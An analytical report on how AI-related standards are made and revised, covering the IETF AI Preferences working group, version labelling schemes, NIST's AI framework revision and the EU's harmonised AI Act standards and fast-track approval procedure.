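The economist Timothy Simcoe studied how the IETF set standards from 1993 to 2003 in *Standard Setting Committees* (2012). During that period, the internet rapidly became a commercial network and the IETF took longer to finish its standards. He models the delay as a bargaining problem in which companies that would gain from different versions of a standard have a reason to hold out for the one they prefer.

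To test this, Simcoe compared drafts intended to become standards with drafts that the IETF would publish without endorsing as standards. Working groups produced both kinds, but companies have more reason to fight over a standard because others are likely to build products that follow it. If more complicated technology were the cause, both kinds of draft should have slowed. Simcoe also used participants' email addresses to estimate how commercial each group was. Standards slowed relative to the other drafts as commercial involvement grew, and Simcoe linked the slowdown to conflict over who would benefit.

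The comparison is a sensible way to separate commercial conflict from general complexity, but it can't fully rule out that standards became harder to design in ways that other documents did not. The results also come from one organisation in an unusual decade, so they aren't a reliable forecast for AI standards.

### The AI Preferences working group

Commercial interests are also at stake in the IETF's work on AI. Many publishers want a say in how AI companies use their material, and any definition the IETF adopts could affect both sides. *AI Preferences (aipref)*, a record of the working group's history, dates the group's charter to 7 January 2025. The group was to produce a vocabulary for stating preferences and a way to attach them to content, both by the end of August that year. A newspaper could then state, for example, that it wants its articles to appear in search results but not to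 be used to train AI models.

The work seemed to go well at first. Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) reports that at a two-day meeting in July, the chairs saw a reasonable level of consensus on the vocabulary, though two issues remained. Open Future has an interest in the result, because it wrote the original proposal and one of the draft's two editors works there. On 4 September the chairs issued a last call, giving participants two weeks to support the draft or object.

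Eric Rescorla replied with a long technical critique, reproduced in *Re: WG Last Call* (Nottingham, 2025). Rescorla pointed out that a crawler has to process a page automatically to find its links, so a publisher who refused the draft's broad "automated processing" category would be refusing all crawling. Rescorla also argued that the categories for AI training depended too heavily on how current systems work. A future system might train on only a little material and look up the rest when answering a question. The result for a website would be the same, but the draft's training categories wouldn't cover the material the system looked up. Rescorla wanted the group to define categories by what a service does with the content, such as directing people to an article or producing a substitute for it.

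Mark Nottingham, one of the group's two chairs, turned this message into eight issues for the group to resolve and asked Rescorla to point out anything missing. In Resnick's version of rough consensus, the group is supposed to take up issues like these even if only one person raises them, regardless of how many people support the draft.

Other participants also raised fundamental problems. In IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), the group acknowledged that it had not expected this response and explained why it was starting again with a different approach. AI is a technique that programmers use for many purposes, including search, translation and accessibility, so asking publishers whether they permit AI was a little like asking whether they permit a particular programming language.

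At a meeting in Zürich, participants worked out three new categories: producing foundation models, using content in AI output, and search. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2025) describes this as a shift from input-based to output-based categories. The new proposal didn't have consensus either. By December, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) had dropped the AI output category, leaving two.

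In March 2026 Nottingham reported that the group had removed many of the contentious terms (IETF, 2026). It was making progress at special meetings but little between them. The following month it was still discussing how to define training and search, and whether to add a category for AI use. IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-aipref-01* (2026) list the meeting's decisions as preliminary until the mailing list confirmed them. Confirming decisions on the list protects people who couldn't attend, but it also means that a compromise reached at the meeting can be undone afterwards.

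Keller and Thomson (2026) issued another version on 19 August, with a warning that its contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS" in whole or in part. It still has two categories, training and search. Training covers any use of content to modify the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content. Search covers applications that direct people to the original source and excludes summaries.

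These definitions leave a large gap. If a chatbot fetches a newspaper article and summarises it without training on it, neither category applies. The newspaper would have no standard way to object, even though people may read the summary instead of visiting its website. Rescorla's point about systems that look up material instead of training on it therefore still applies. The group has, however, removed a list of reasons for ignoring preferences, such as research and accessibility, as Rescorla wanted. Even a complete vocabulary would only let publishers state a preference, since the draft lets companies decide whether to follow it.

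The group had moved its deadline to August 2026, and it missed that one too. Another draft followed on 14 September. By early November, the IETF's archive of the group's mailing list held 1,589 messages, and Nottingham was asking for proposals on unresolved issues and polling participants about a possible meeting in February 2027. At 22 months, the work was far behind the group's own plan, though not especially slow compared with the 36 months that ISO allows.

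A ballot in September 2025 might have given publishers a standard much sooner, but it might also have approved a category so broad that a publisher could block search engines by mistake. Because the group needed rough consensus, it had to deal with that defect. Rough consensus seems less suited to the remaining disagreement, which is partly about how much control publishers should have over AI summaries of their work. A chair can use technical judgement to decide whether a definition works, but it is much harder to justify using that judgement to decide whose interests should come first.

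## Version numbers, living documents and substantive changes

After an organisation approves a change, it has to issue the new text with a label that distinguishes it from the old one. An auditor needs to know exactly which text a company promised to follow. A customer may also want to know whether the new requirements are stricter, looser or just more clearly worded, and most version labels convey this poorly.

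Suppose a safety standard requires developers to test each model before release, and its committee adds a requirement to test again six months after release. Five widely used systems would each record this change differently.

### Fixed texts: RFCs and ISO editions

At the IETF, nobody edits an RFC after publication. A change would require a new RFC, with a label at the top linking it to the old one. "Obsoletes" means that the new RFC replaces the old one completely. "Updates" means that it changes or adds to the old one, so developers have to read both. A short RFC containing only the six-month test would update the original, while a full rewrite would obsolete it.

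Updates are easy to miss because the old file doesn't mention them. In 1997, Scott Bradner's RFC 2119 defined "MUST", "SHOULD" and similar words for use in IETF documents. Readers then disagreed about whether a lower-case "must" had the same force. In 2017, Barry Leiba's RFC 8174 specified that only the capitalised words carry the defined meanings. The original text of RFC 2119 is unchanged, though the online RFC index links the two documents.

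ISO and IEC identify each edition of a standard by its year, as in ISO/IEC 42001:2023. The committee could add the six-month test in a new edition or in an amendment, which is a separate document that changes the technical content of the current edition. A corrigendum corrects an error or an ambiguity. ISO has normally allowed only two amendments before it expects a new edition, so its rules don't end up as scattered as the IETF's.

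National bodies also review each International Standard at least every five years. A standard they confirm keeps its old date. The year in the title is therefore the year the text was published, and a standard dated 2015 may have passed a review last year.

The year matters most when another document cites the standard. A contract that cites "ISO/IEC 42001:2023" keeps the 2023 text even if the committee later revises the standard. Without the year, the citation normally refers to the latest edition, including its amendments, so the parties have agreed to follow future changes too.

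### Semantic versioning

Many software projects use semantic versioning, a set of rules by Tom Preston-Werner, a co-founder of GitHub. The three numbers in a version such as 2.4.1 are called major, minor and patch. Maintainers raise the patch number for a bug fix, the minor number for an addition that existing programs can ignore, and the major number for a change that could stop existing programs from working.

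Under these rules, a program that uses version 2.4.1 of a component can install 2.5.0 automatically but wait for a human to check 3.0.0. If the safety standard used the same rules, the six-month test would change its version number from 1.0.0 to 2.0.0, because a developer who tests only before release would no longer conform.

### Dated versions and negotiation

The Model Context Protocol uses dates instead. The current version is 2026-07-28, the date when the maintainers last made a change that was incompatible with earlier software. The maintainers can still make compatible changes to this version without altering the date, and its text becomes fixed only when a newer version replaces it. Two developers who read "2026-07-28" a few months apart may therefore have read slightly different documents.

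Programs that use different versions can still work together if there is a version they both support. Each request states which version it uses. If the server supports that version, it can answer. Otherwise it returns an error listing the versions it does support, and the program can try again with one of those or tell the user that they have no version in common. A program can also ask for the list in advance. Under the original rules in Model Context Protocol's *Versioning*, the two sides agreed on one version at the start of a session. The protocol no longer has sessions, so every request now has to state its version.

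The maintainers also mark a feature as deprecated before they remove it, and normally keep it in the specification for at least another twelve months, or ninety days in expedited cases. The Model Context Protocol index includes a completed proposal to deprecate three features, including logging. Developers also had about ten weeks to test the incompatible changes before the July 2026 release, according to *MCP Server Versioning and Backwards Compatibility* (2026), a guide on a personal website.

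Negotiation saves everyone from upgrading on the same day, but it would be dangerous for safety requirements, because the less careful side could pick the older rules. Web encryption had this problem in 2014, when Google researchers described an attack called POODLE, in which someone interfering with a connection could make a browser and a website fall back to an obsolete form of encryption and exploit its weaknesses. Similarly, a developer who didn't want to run the six-month test could declare conformity with the earlier version, so a safety standard needs a date after which the old version no longer counts.

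### Living standards

WHATWG, a group led by the main browser makers, maintains HTML, the language of web pages, as a "living standard" with no version number. When the editors merge a change, it becomes part of the standard straight away. An AI safety standard maintained this way would add the six-month test without issuing a new version.

This works well for browsers, which update themselves every few weeks. A numbered edition would preserve known mistakes, and a new browser built from it would repeat them. The World Wide Web Consortium, another standards body, used to publish its own numbered versions of HTML, but in 2019 it agreed to collaborate on WHATWG's text instead.

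A living standard would be much harder to audit against, because the requirements could change halfway through an audit. WHATWG keeps a permanent snapshot of the text after every change, so a certificate could cite one of those. But the snapshot would then serve as a fixed edition without a committee having judged that this was a sensible point to stop making changes.

### When nobody fails but the standard gets weaker

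None of these labels directly shows which systems a revision affects. The method below for working this out is original to this report, and no standards body has adopted it.

Let C1 be the set of systems that conform to the old version of a standard, and C2 the set that conform to the new one. If the two sets are the same, the revision was editorial, however many words changed. If C2 is smaller, some systems that used to conform now fail. If C2 is larger, every system that used to conform still does, but customers can conclude less from conformance, because the newly conforming systems may lack properties that every system in C1 had.

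Suppose a standard includes the requirement "Before release, outside experts shall spend at least 100 hours trying to obtain dangerous biological information from the model." Suppose also that three models are on the market, and outside experts tested them for 40, 120 and 250 hours.

| Minimum in the standard | Models that conform | Models that newly fail | What a customer can count on |
|---|---|---|---|
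| 100 hours (old version) | 120 and 250 hours | | 100 hours of testing |
| 200 hours | 250 hours | 120 hours | 200 hours of testing |
| 30 hours | All three | None | 30 hours of testing |

Under semantic versioning, raising the minimum testing time to 200 hours is a breaking change, so the standard becomes 2.0. Lowering it to 30 hours can pass as a compatible change, version 1.1, because every developer who conformed before still conforms. A hospital that accepts any 1.x certificate might never look at the new text, and could then buy a model with 40 hours of testing, which the old version would have excluded.

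Semantic versioning isn't really at fault here, since its rules protect the people who depend on the software. A careful software maintainer would also treat a broken promise as a breaking change. If a component stopped returning results in alphabetical order, programs that relied on the order would fail, and the maintainer should raise the major number.

However, developers have to meet a safety standard, while customers, regulators and the public rely on them meeting it. A stricter test costs developers money and gives everyone else more assurance, and a weaker test does the reverse. An editor who checks only whether any system that used to pass now fails is considering only the developers' point of view. A revision is compatible for both groups only if the same systems conform before and after it.

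Many revisions make a standard stricter in some ways and looser in others. Suppose the committee replaces the 100 hours of expert testing with an automated test of 5,000 questions. The model with 40 hours might pass, while the one with 250 hours might fail because its developer never ran the automated test. Some developers would lose their certificates, and customers would no longer be assured that a human expert had tried to misuse the model. A single version number can't show both effects, but a changelog could if it marked each requirement as stricter, looser, replaced or unchanged in effect.

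A larger C2 doesn't always reduce safety. If experts learn nothing new after the first 30 hours, the committee was right to stop requiring 100. A smaller C2 may also exclude good systems because of a bad test. Comparing the sets shows who should review a revision, but those reviewers still have to judge whether it is an improvement.

It is also hard to apply to vague requirements. Nobody can list the systems that meet a duty to carry out "appropriate testing", because auditors will disagree about what is appropriate. As with the definitions in ISO/IEC 22989, a change in another document can also change which systems comply while the standard's own text and version number stay the same. If a new definition of "model" left out adapted versions of existing models, developers could stop testing those versions.

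### Who decides whether a change is editorial

Whether a change is editorial or substantive usually determines the procedure for making it. Technical changes to an ISO/IEC draft after the enquiry ballot normally lead to another ballot, but corrections don't. In the Model Context Protocol project, a clarification can skip the proposal process. WHATWG's editors need support from at least two browser makers to change what browsers must do, but not to make an editorial change. The person who wants a change is often the first to classify it as editorial or substantive.

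The number of words changed is a poor guide to whether a change is substantive. Replacing "should" with "shall" turns a recommendation into a requirement, while a committee could reorganise forty pages without affecting anyone. Clarifications are the hardest cases. An editor might think "outside experts" was ambiguous and change it to "experts outside the development team". A company could then use its own staff from another department, so the standard now permits more than it did, even though the editor may believe that this is what the committee always meant.

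At the IETF, anyone can report an error in a published RFC, and a member of the IESG can verify the report, reject it or hold it for a future revision. A verified error should be a mistake that was already there at publication. If the group has since changed its mind, it needs a new RFC. This rule makes it harder to present a new policy as a correction, but applying it depends on people agreeing about what they originally intended.

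A simpler safeguard would be to let anyone affected by an "editorial" change demand the full procedure. Some people would misuse this to delay harmless corrections, but a committee can easily publish corrections in batches and give readers two weeks to object. The 40-hour developer has no reason to object to the new wording on outside experts, so customers and the public must have the right to object too.

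### What version 1.0 claims

In semantic versioning, anything can change before version 1.0.0, which defines the interface users can start to rely on. The Model Context Protocol has never had a version 1.0, and its version dates don't indicate how mature the maintainers think it is.

Version 1.0 can also be a claim to legitimacy. AIISP, a small specification about paying people who contribute data to AI systems, reserves 1.0 for a text approved by a multi-stakeholder body. That body would include the editor and representatives of workers, AI companies, open-source developers, academics and communities affected by data centres. It doesn't exist yet, and the document that will explain how to fill its seats is a stub. Until the body exists, the editor, Austin Harshberger, makes the final decisions, so the specification remains at version 0.x.

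Harshberger is open about this and about a financial interest, which is that the editor's company intends to run the payment system. Holding back the 1.0 label sensibly avoids claiming support the specification doesn't have. But the plan for later versions has a gap, because only a revision that breaks the data format needs a new round of approval, as version 2.0. Versions numbered 1.x can include any "backward-compatible" change, so it isn't clear that the new body would get another vote if the editor weakened a duty to contributors without changing the data format.

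### The revision of NIST's AI framework

*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (NIST, 2023) opens with a versioning plan. The first number changes only for major revisions, and the second changes for minor ones, as in 1.1. A table lists every change with its date and a description. NIST calls the framework a "living document", but unlike WHATWG's standards, its text stays fixed between numbered versions. NIST expected to hold a review with formal input from the AI community by 2028. It planned to update a companion playbook of suggested actions more often, considering comments twice a year.

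Before that review, the White House directed NIST to revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The instruction was in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, quoted here from the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation.

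The framework mentions diversity in several places. It consists largely of outcomes for organisations to achieve, grouped into categories and subcategories. One category covers prioritising workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when managing AI risks. Under it, a subcategory calls for a diverse team to inform decisions about risk, with examples that include demographics, disciplines and expertise. Another subcategory, on understanding the setting in which a system will operate, also refers to demographic diversity. The framework also mentions harm to the environment and the planet, but the Action Plan doesn't explain whether that counts as a reference to climate change.

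If NIST kept the subcategory on diverse teams but deleted "demographics" from its examples, every organisation that achieved the old outcome would still achieve the new one, so the change would be backward-compatible. But a city buying software to screen job applicants would have less reason to assume that people from different backgrounds had considered how the software might go wrong. That assurance is already limited, because the framework is voluntary and organisations can choose which subcategories to use.

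On 9 December 2026, more than sixteen months after the instruction, NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 for public comment. The draft renames the framework the Super Intelligence Risk Management Framework because the administration is trying to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026). It responds to the Action Plan and gives more attention to AI agents, generative AI and the benefits of the technology, but keeps the same four functions and 72 subcategories. gHale describes it as backward-compatible, so organisations that already use the framework won't need to make significant changes.

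That is useful for those organisations, but it doesn't settle whether NIST removed the topics. A subcategory still counts as one subcategory if its wording is weakened, and deleting an expectation is about the most compatible change an agency can make. gHale doesn't list any deletions. The best way to check is with a redline, a copy with every change marked, which anyone can make by comparing the two texts.

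The number also does not reliably show the size of the revision. Under semantic versioning, a compatible revision with new material would be 1.1. NIST's plan reserves the first number for "major revisions" without defining them by compatibility, so NIST can call this one 2.0 under its own rule. It had just finalised an update to its Privacy Framework as version 1.1. According to Data Governance Signal's *NIST finalises Privacy Framework 1.1*, that update brought the document closer to NIST's cybersecurity framework, added a section on innovation and moved some of the guidance to the web.

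NIST developed version 1.0 through a formal request for information, three workshops, and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. The public can comment on the draft of version 2.0 until 8 February 2027, and NIST may well improve it in response. But the White House had announced what it wanted on the topics in the Action Plan before the consultation opened, so anyone who asks NIST to keep the wording on diversity is asking an agency to go against its own government. NIST discloses the instruction in a notice above the online text of version 1.0, which at least makes the source of the change clear.

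A new version can affect people who never chose to follow it. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, referred to "the latest version" of NIST's framework as one of the models for a company's risk management. With that wording, a federal agency can change what a state law refers to without a vote in the state. Because of the new name, lawyers would also have to decide whether a framework for "super intelligence" is a version of the one for artificial intelligence.

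### How long standards last

In *The Dynamics of Standards* (2008), Tineke Egyedi and Knut Blind challenged the idea that standards stay fixed once agreed. They found that change can be frequent and rapid, especially in information technology. Stable standards make it cheaper for companies to do business with each other, but new technology and intellectual property disputes force revisions.

The AI documents fit this pattern. The Model Context Protocol had five dated versions between November 2024 and July 2026, about one every five months on average. NIST's framework had been out for just under four years when the draft of its successor appeared. These figures aren't directly comparable, since faults show up sooner in a protocol that programs use every second than in a guide for managers. The figures also leave out compatible changes, which don't give the protocol a new date. A standard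 can appear unchanged for years even though its committee has amended it twice.

Egyedi and Mostafa Hashem Sherif, also writing in 2008, identified several reasons why standards change that have little to do with new inventions. The scope may have been too wide to work, the wording may have been ambiguous, or companies may have implemented only part of the standard to save money. The process can also be at fault, for instance if an important stakeholder was absent. A committee that leaves out customers to finish sooner may therefore have to reopen the text once customers start using it.

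## European AI standards: their legal effect and the shortened approval procedure

When CEN and CENELEC revise an AI standard, they can also change the easiest way for a company to comply with the law. The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. If a company follows a harmonised standard, authorities have to presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity.

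In October 2025, with the AI standards badly late, CEN and CENELEC shortened the procedure for approving them. A draft could now become a European standard after a public consultation and one vote instead of two. For drafts approved this way, the committee would deal with the consultation comments in the next version.

### From the Commission's request to the presumption

The EU has divided product rules between legislation and standards since 1985. The European Commission explained how this works for AI in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. CEN and CENELEC draft the standards in a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021.

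| Step | Who decides | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on particular subjects by a deadline |
| Drafting | JTC 21 | Experts write the text in working groups |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies | Anyone can comment through a national body, and the national bodies vote |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | They accept or reject the final text |
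| Publication | CEN and CENELEC | They issue the text as a European standard |
| Assessment and reference | Commission | Officials check the standard against the Act, and the Commission decides whether to publish the reference |

Only EN 18286, on quality management, has reached the last step. Its enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, according to the law firm CMS's briefing *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* (2025). At the end of July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that the standard had been published. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the Commission's decision to publish the reference took effect on 14 October. For about eleven weeks, companies could follow the published standard without gaining a presumption of conformity.

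The Commission has considerable influence over the standards, although it does not write them. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21 without a vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their structure and how they fitted together. Their checklist calls for clear wording and reproducible tests. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), each standard also needs an Annex Z, which matches its clauses to provisions of the law. A company can use the annex to see which legal requirements the presumption covers.

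An international standard cannot necessarily replace a harmonised European one. The European Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management requirement because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally on what "risk" means and what a management system is for. CEN and CENELEC have nevertheless consulted on adopting it as a European standard. Adoption would not make it a harmonised standard, so a company could be certified to it and still have no presumption of conformity with the Act.

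### A vote weighted by population

National bodies vote in both the enquiry and the formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC's internal regulations require a double majority, excluding abstentions. At least 55% of the members voting must be in favour, and their countries must have at least 65% of the total population of the countries that voted.

Suppose 20 national bodies vote on a draft and 15 support it. If the five opponents come from large countries that together have 40% of the population, the draft fails. In an ISO ballot of participating members, it would pass with the same 15 to 5 split. The European rule makes it easier for a few large countries to block a standard, but the 55% test stops them from imposing one on the others.

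### How the courts made standards part of EU law

A dispute over a building in Dublin required the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, to decide what kind of document a harmonised standard is. A contractor, James Elliott Construction, had bought crushed rock from Irish Asphalt to lay under the floors of a youth centre. The rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the building cracked. The contractor sued, and the dispute depended partly on a European standard for this type of material. Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the standard, given that a private body had written it.

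In 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret a harmonised standard, because the standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. It also ruled that the standard at issue did not bind the Irish courts in deciding a dispute over a private contract. The Court could therefore be asked to interpret an ambiguous sentence in EN 18286, and JTC 21's own view of what the sentence was meant to say would not be final.

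The Court gave the Commission's control over the process as one reason for treating standards in this way. The European Commission accepts that it must subject the work to "detailed monitoring" and check the final drafts. After the judgment, it wrote new guidance for officials and moved references to standards from the communications series of the Official Journal to the legislation series.

If standards are part of the law, people affected by them have a strong claim to read them, but standards bodies make money by selling copies. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In 2024 the Court of Justice overturned the refusal, holding that an overriding public interest justified disclosure.

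The European Commission reads this judgment narrowly. In its view, the right of access begins only when it publishes the reference to a standard, because the standard has no legal effect before then. It also considers drafts, agendas and minutes to be outside the judgment. On this reading, the public can now ask the Commission for EN 18286 but had no equivalent right while the text could still be changed. People could see the draft during the public enquiry, but the earlier discussions that shaped it remained confidential.

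### What a new edition means for companies using the old one

The Official Journal refers to EN 18286:2026, including the year, so the presumption applies to that edition. If JTC 21 publishes a stricter edition in 2028, a company that follows it gets no presumption from it until the Commission has assessed it and published a new reference. Until then, the 2026 edition still gives the presumption, even if CEN and CENELEC have already withdrawn it.

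When the Commission publishes the new reference, it normally gives companies a transition period in which following either edition gives them the presumption. After that, a company that still follows the 2026 edition loses the presumption and must show by some other means that it meets the Act. It hasn't necessarily broken the law, because harmonised standards are voluntary. But a small company selling recruitment software, for example, might have to pay for legal and technical advice that it didn't need under the old reference.

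The Commission expects references in the normative text of harmonised standards to be dated, so that the requirements can't change without a Commission decision. If EN 18286 took a definition from ISO/IEC 22989 without giving a year, for example, an ISO and IEC committee could change what EN 18286 requires by revising that definition.

Dated references make the requirements more predictable, but they can preserve outdated ones. By December 2025, according to ETUC, national bodies had approved an amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 covering generative AI. A European standard that cites the 2022 edition by year does not incorporate the amendment. To incorporate it, JTC 21 would have to revise the European standard, and the Commission would then have to assess the revision.

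### The Commission's power to write its own specifications

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt "common specifications" if CEN and CENELEC refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver inadequate standards. These specifications also create a presumption of conformity. Providers of high-risk systems have somewhat less freedom to depart from them than from a standard, because they must then justify their own solution as at least equivalent.

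In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission wrote that it was not planning to use this power. It would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate, and it might issue guidance to fill the gaps in the meantime. Its reluctance is understandable, because national standards bodies would lose their vote on the text and the Commission would have to do technical work for which it currently depends on JTC 21's experts. But the power gives the Commission a strong position in discussions about the drafts, since everyone involved knows that it could take over the work.

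### Why the standards were late

The Commission made its first request in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act's final text appeared in the Official Journal. The deadline was April 2025, so the committee had only about nine months to finish after the final text was published.

CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, and the Commission issued a new request in 2025. *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), a presentation by JTC 21's secretariat to national officials, gives the new deadline as August 2026, while the European Parliament gives August 2025. CEN and CENELEC had published only EN 18286 by the end of August 2026, so they missed the new deadline whichever date is correct.

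The secretariat attributed the delay to the technical difficulty of the work and the time needed to reach consensus. It added that many of the experts who had joined were new to drafting standards. ETUC reported that Commission representatives at a plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025 attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise.

Giving the work to a few capable people would save time with few drawbacks if JTC 21 mainly lacked experienced drafters. If members disagreed about what the standards should require, a small group could write a clean text quickly without resolving the disagreement. In late 2025 the working group for the risk management draft was dealing with more than 400 "reconsideration requests", which suggests at least some disagreement, although some of the requests may have concerned minor points.

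### The October 2025 decision

The Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise their committees, met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, aimed at making the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes how the package would work.

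JTC 21 would form a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee. The group would finish six of the most delayed drafts and send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". Each draft would then go to public enquiry as usual. If the enquiry vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC could skip the formal vote and publish the standard. JTC 21 would address the enquiry comments in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

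National bodies would therefore vote only once, still under the double majority rule. Under the October package, a European draft could skip the final vote even if the comments had shown that it needed technical changes, whereas ISO skips its final ballot only when a draft needs none.

CEN-CENELEC defended the package as "an exceptional and temporary measure" that responded to urgent demand. It pointed out that the enquiry would remain open to everyone and that it had consulted the organisations representing small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests. It also said the decision balanced timely delivery with inclusiveness, transparency and consensus. Such exceptions aren't unusual in themselves. The IETF, for example, has a written variance procedure for them.

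### Objections to the shortcut

The most serious weakness is the treatment of comments. Suppose an association of hospitals finds during the enquiry that a required accuracy test would miss errors affecting older patients. Under the normal procedure, the committee could correct the test and put the new text to a formal vote. Under the October package, CEN and CENELEC could publish the faulty test and correct it in the next version. A national body that agreed with the hospitals could oppose the test only by voting against the whole draft. If the Commission then published the reference, the presumption of conformity would apply to a test the committee already planned to replace.

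The timing of the Commission's checks adds to this problem. At the Copenhagen meeting, its representatives confirmed that they would assess every requested standard before the public enquiry. An early check makes sense if there may be no later chance to repair a draft, but JTC 21 may then hesitate to accept a late correction that could require a new assessment.

Companies also have reason to worry about stability. Once a standard is published, they will start building procedures around it and paying auditors to check them. If JTC 21 starts on a new version straight away, with many unresolved comments to work through, many of those companies may have to redo some of this work within a few years. A slower first edition might have cost them less overall.

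The small drafting group raises a separate concern about participation. Limiting it to experts who are already active is efficient, because newcomers would need time to catch up, but it favours organisations that could afford to send people to meetings for years. The working groups can still comment on its drafts, but shaping a text while writing it is generally easier than persuading the drafters to change it afterwards.

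The decision may still have been right despite these objections. Without standards, companies would have to interpret the Act's broad requirements themselves, and small companies would probably find this hardest. A flawed standard published before the law takes effect may be more useful than a better one published later. The case for the shortened procedure is weaker when a requirement protects people from harm, because the presumption of conformity makes it harder for authorities to challenge a system that passes an inadequate test.

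Even with the shortened approval procedure, only EN 18286 was available as of October 2026. The European Parliament listed the other standards as still in development.

### How the exception became the default

CEN and CENELEC have since decided to skip the formal vote by default for all European standards, and to publish them directly after a positive enquiry, from the first quarter of 2027, according to *Improving the EN Development Process*. The change will cover drafts that reach the relevant stage after that date, so it could apply to any AI standards that are still unfinished.

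Under the general rule, unlike the October package, the committee must consider all the comments, and the draft must go to a formal vote if the committee agrees on technical changes. The hospitals' objection to the accuracy test would at least get an answer before publication.

But the rule also gives the committee a reason to leave the text unchanged. Members can publish immediately if they decide that the hospitals' correction can wait for a future revision, but if they accept it, they have to prepare a new draft and hold a four-week vote. CEN-CENELEC says the formal vote is for changes that "cannot wait for a future revision", which seems to encourage members to defer corrections. The committee has six weeks after a positive enquiry to decide on the next step, and if it does nothing, the central office goes ahead with publication.

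The AI measure was therefore only partly temporary. The special permission to publish without addressing the comments may lapse, but the single vote will remain. CEN and CENELEC's main argument for the general reform is speed, and it does save time on uncontroversial standards, where a second vote adds little. But they make no exception for standards that will have legal effect.

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed further changes, intended to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four (*EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The proposal would set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission can use common specifications and let other standards organisations contribute. It would also allow companies to use "interim outputs" to support their claims of conformity. Depending on the details, a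 text could then acquire some legal value before the standards body had finished approving it.

The proposal would replace the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation, which governs the process from the Commission's request for a standard to the publication of its reference in the Official Journal. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes openness in computing. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it.

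### Who sits on JTC 21

About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the Copenhagen meeting, and observers came from Japan and Canada. ETUC listed representatives of consumers, trade unions, small businesses and several non-profit organisations among the participants. Other people from non-profits attended as members of national delegations.

It is much harder to find out whom the rest represent. The committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. The code of conduct also restricts what participants can reveal about one another's identity and affiliation. The European Commission therefore has no official statistics on how many experts come from industry.

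The best available figures come from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. According to the Commission, the results show that more than half of the experts are independent or come from civil society organisations, public authorities or academia. But Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates corporate lobbying, says a few large companies dominate the work.

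Both could be partly right. "Independents" might include consultants with clients in the industry, which is why Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to disclose whom they represent. A headcount also doesn't measure influence, because an engineer whose employer pays for full-time standards work can attend more meetings and draft more text than an academic who volunteers a few hours a month.

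EU law recognises four organisations as representing wider interests. They cannot vote on the drafts, but the EU helps fund them, and some hold important roles in JTC 21.

| Organisation | Interest | Average annual EU funding for all standards work | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized companies | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
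| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Appears mainly to monitor the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

Organisations such as ANEC probably had a significant influence on EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC with contributing from the beginning and describes the standard as a stronger safeguard for consumers against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. The European Commission acknowledges, though, that these organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process and with fragmented participation at national level.

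### The Ombudsman's inquiry into transparency

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of one of its working groups. The Commission replied in August that the department concerned did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing affiliations. By then Corporate Europe Observatory had complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in September.

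The group based its complaint on the two court judgments. It argued that if harmonised standards are part of EU law, the Commission has to make sure that the people writing them follow principles of openness and accountability. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, and to introduce rules similar to those for the expert groups that advise the Commission on policy.

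The European Commission replied that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own rules of procedure. It argued that the conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude AI companies, and with them much of the expertise the committee needs. This is a good argument against copying those rules in full, but a less convincing one against publishing affiliations, since a standards body could name an expert's employer without excluding the expert.

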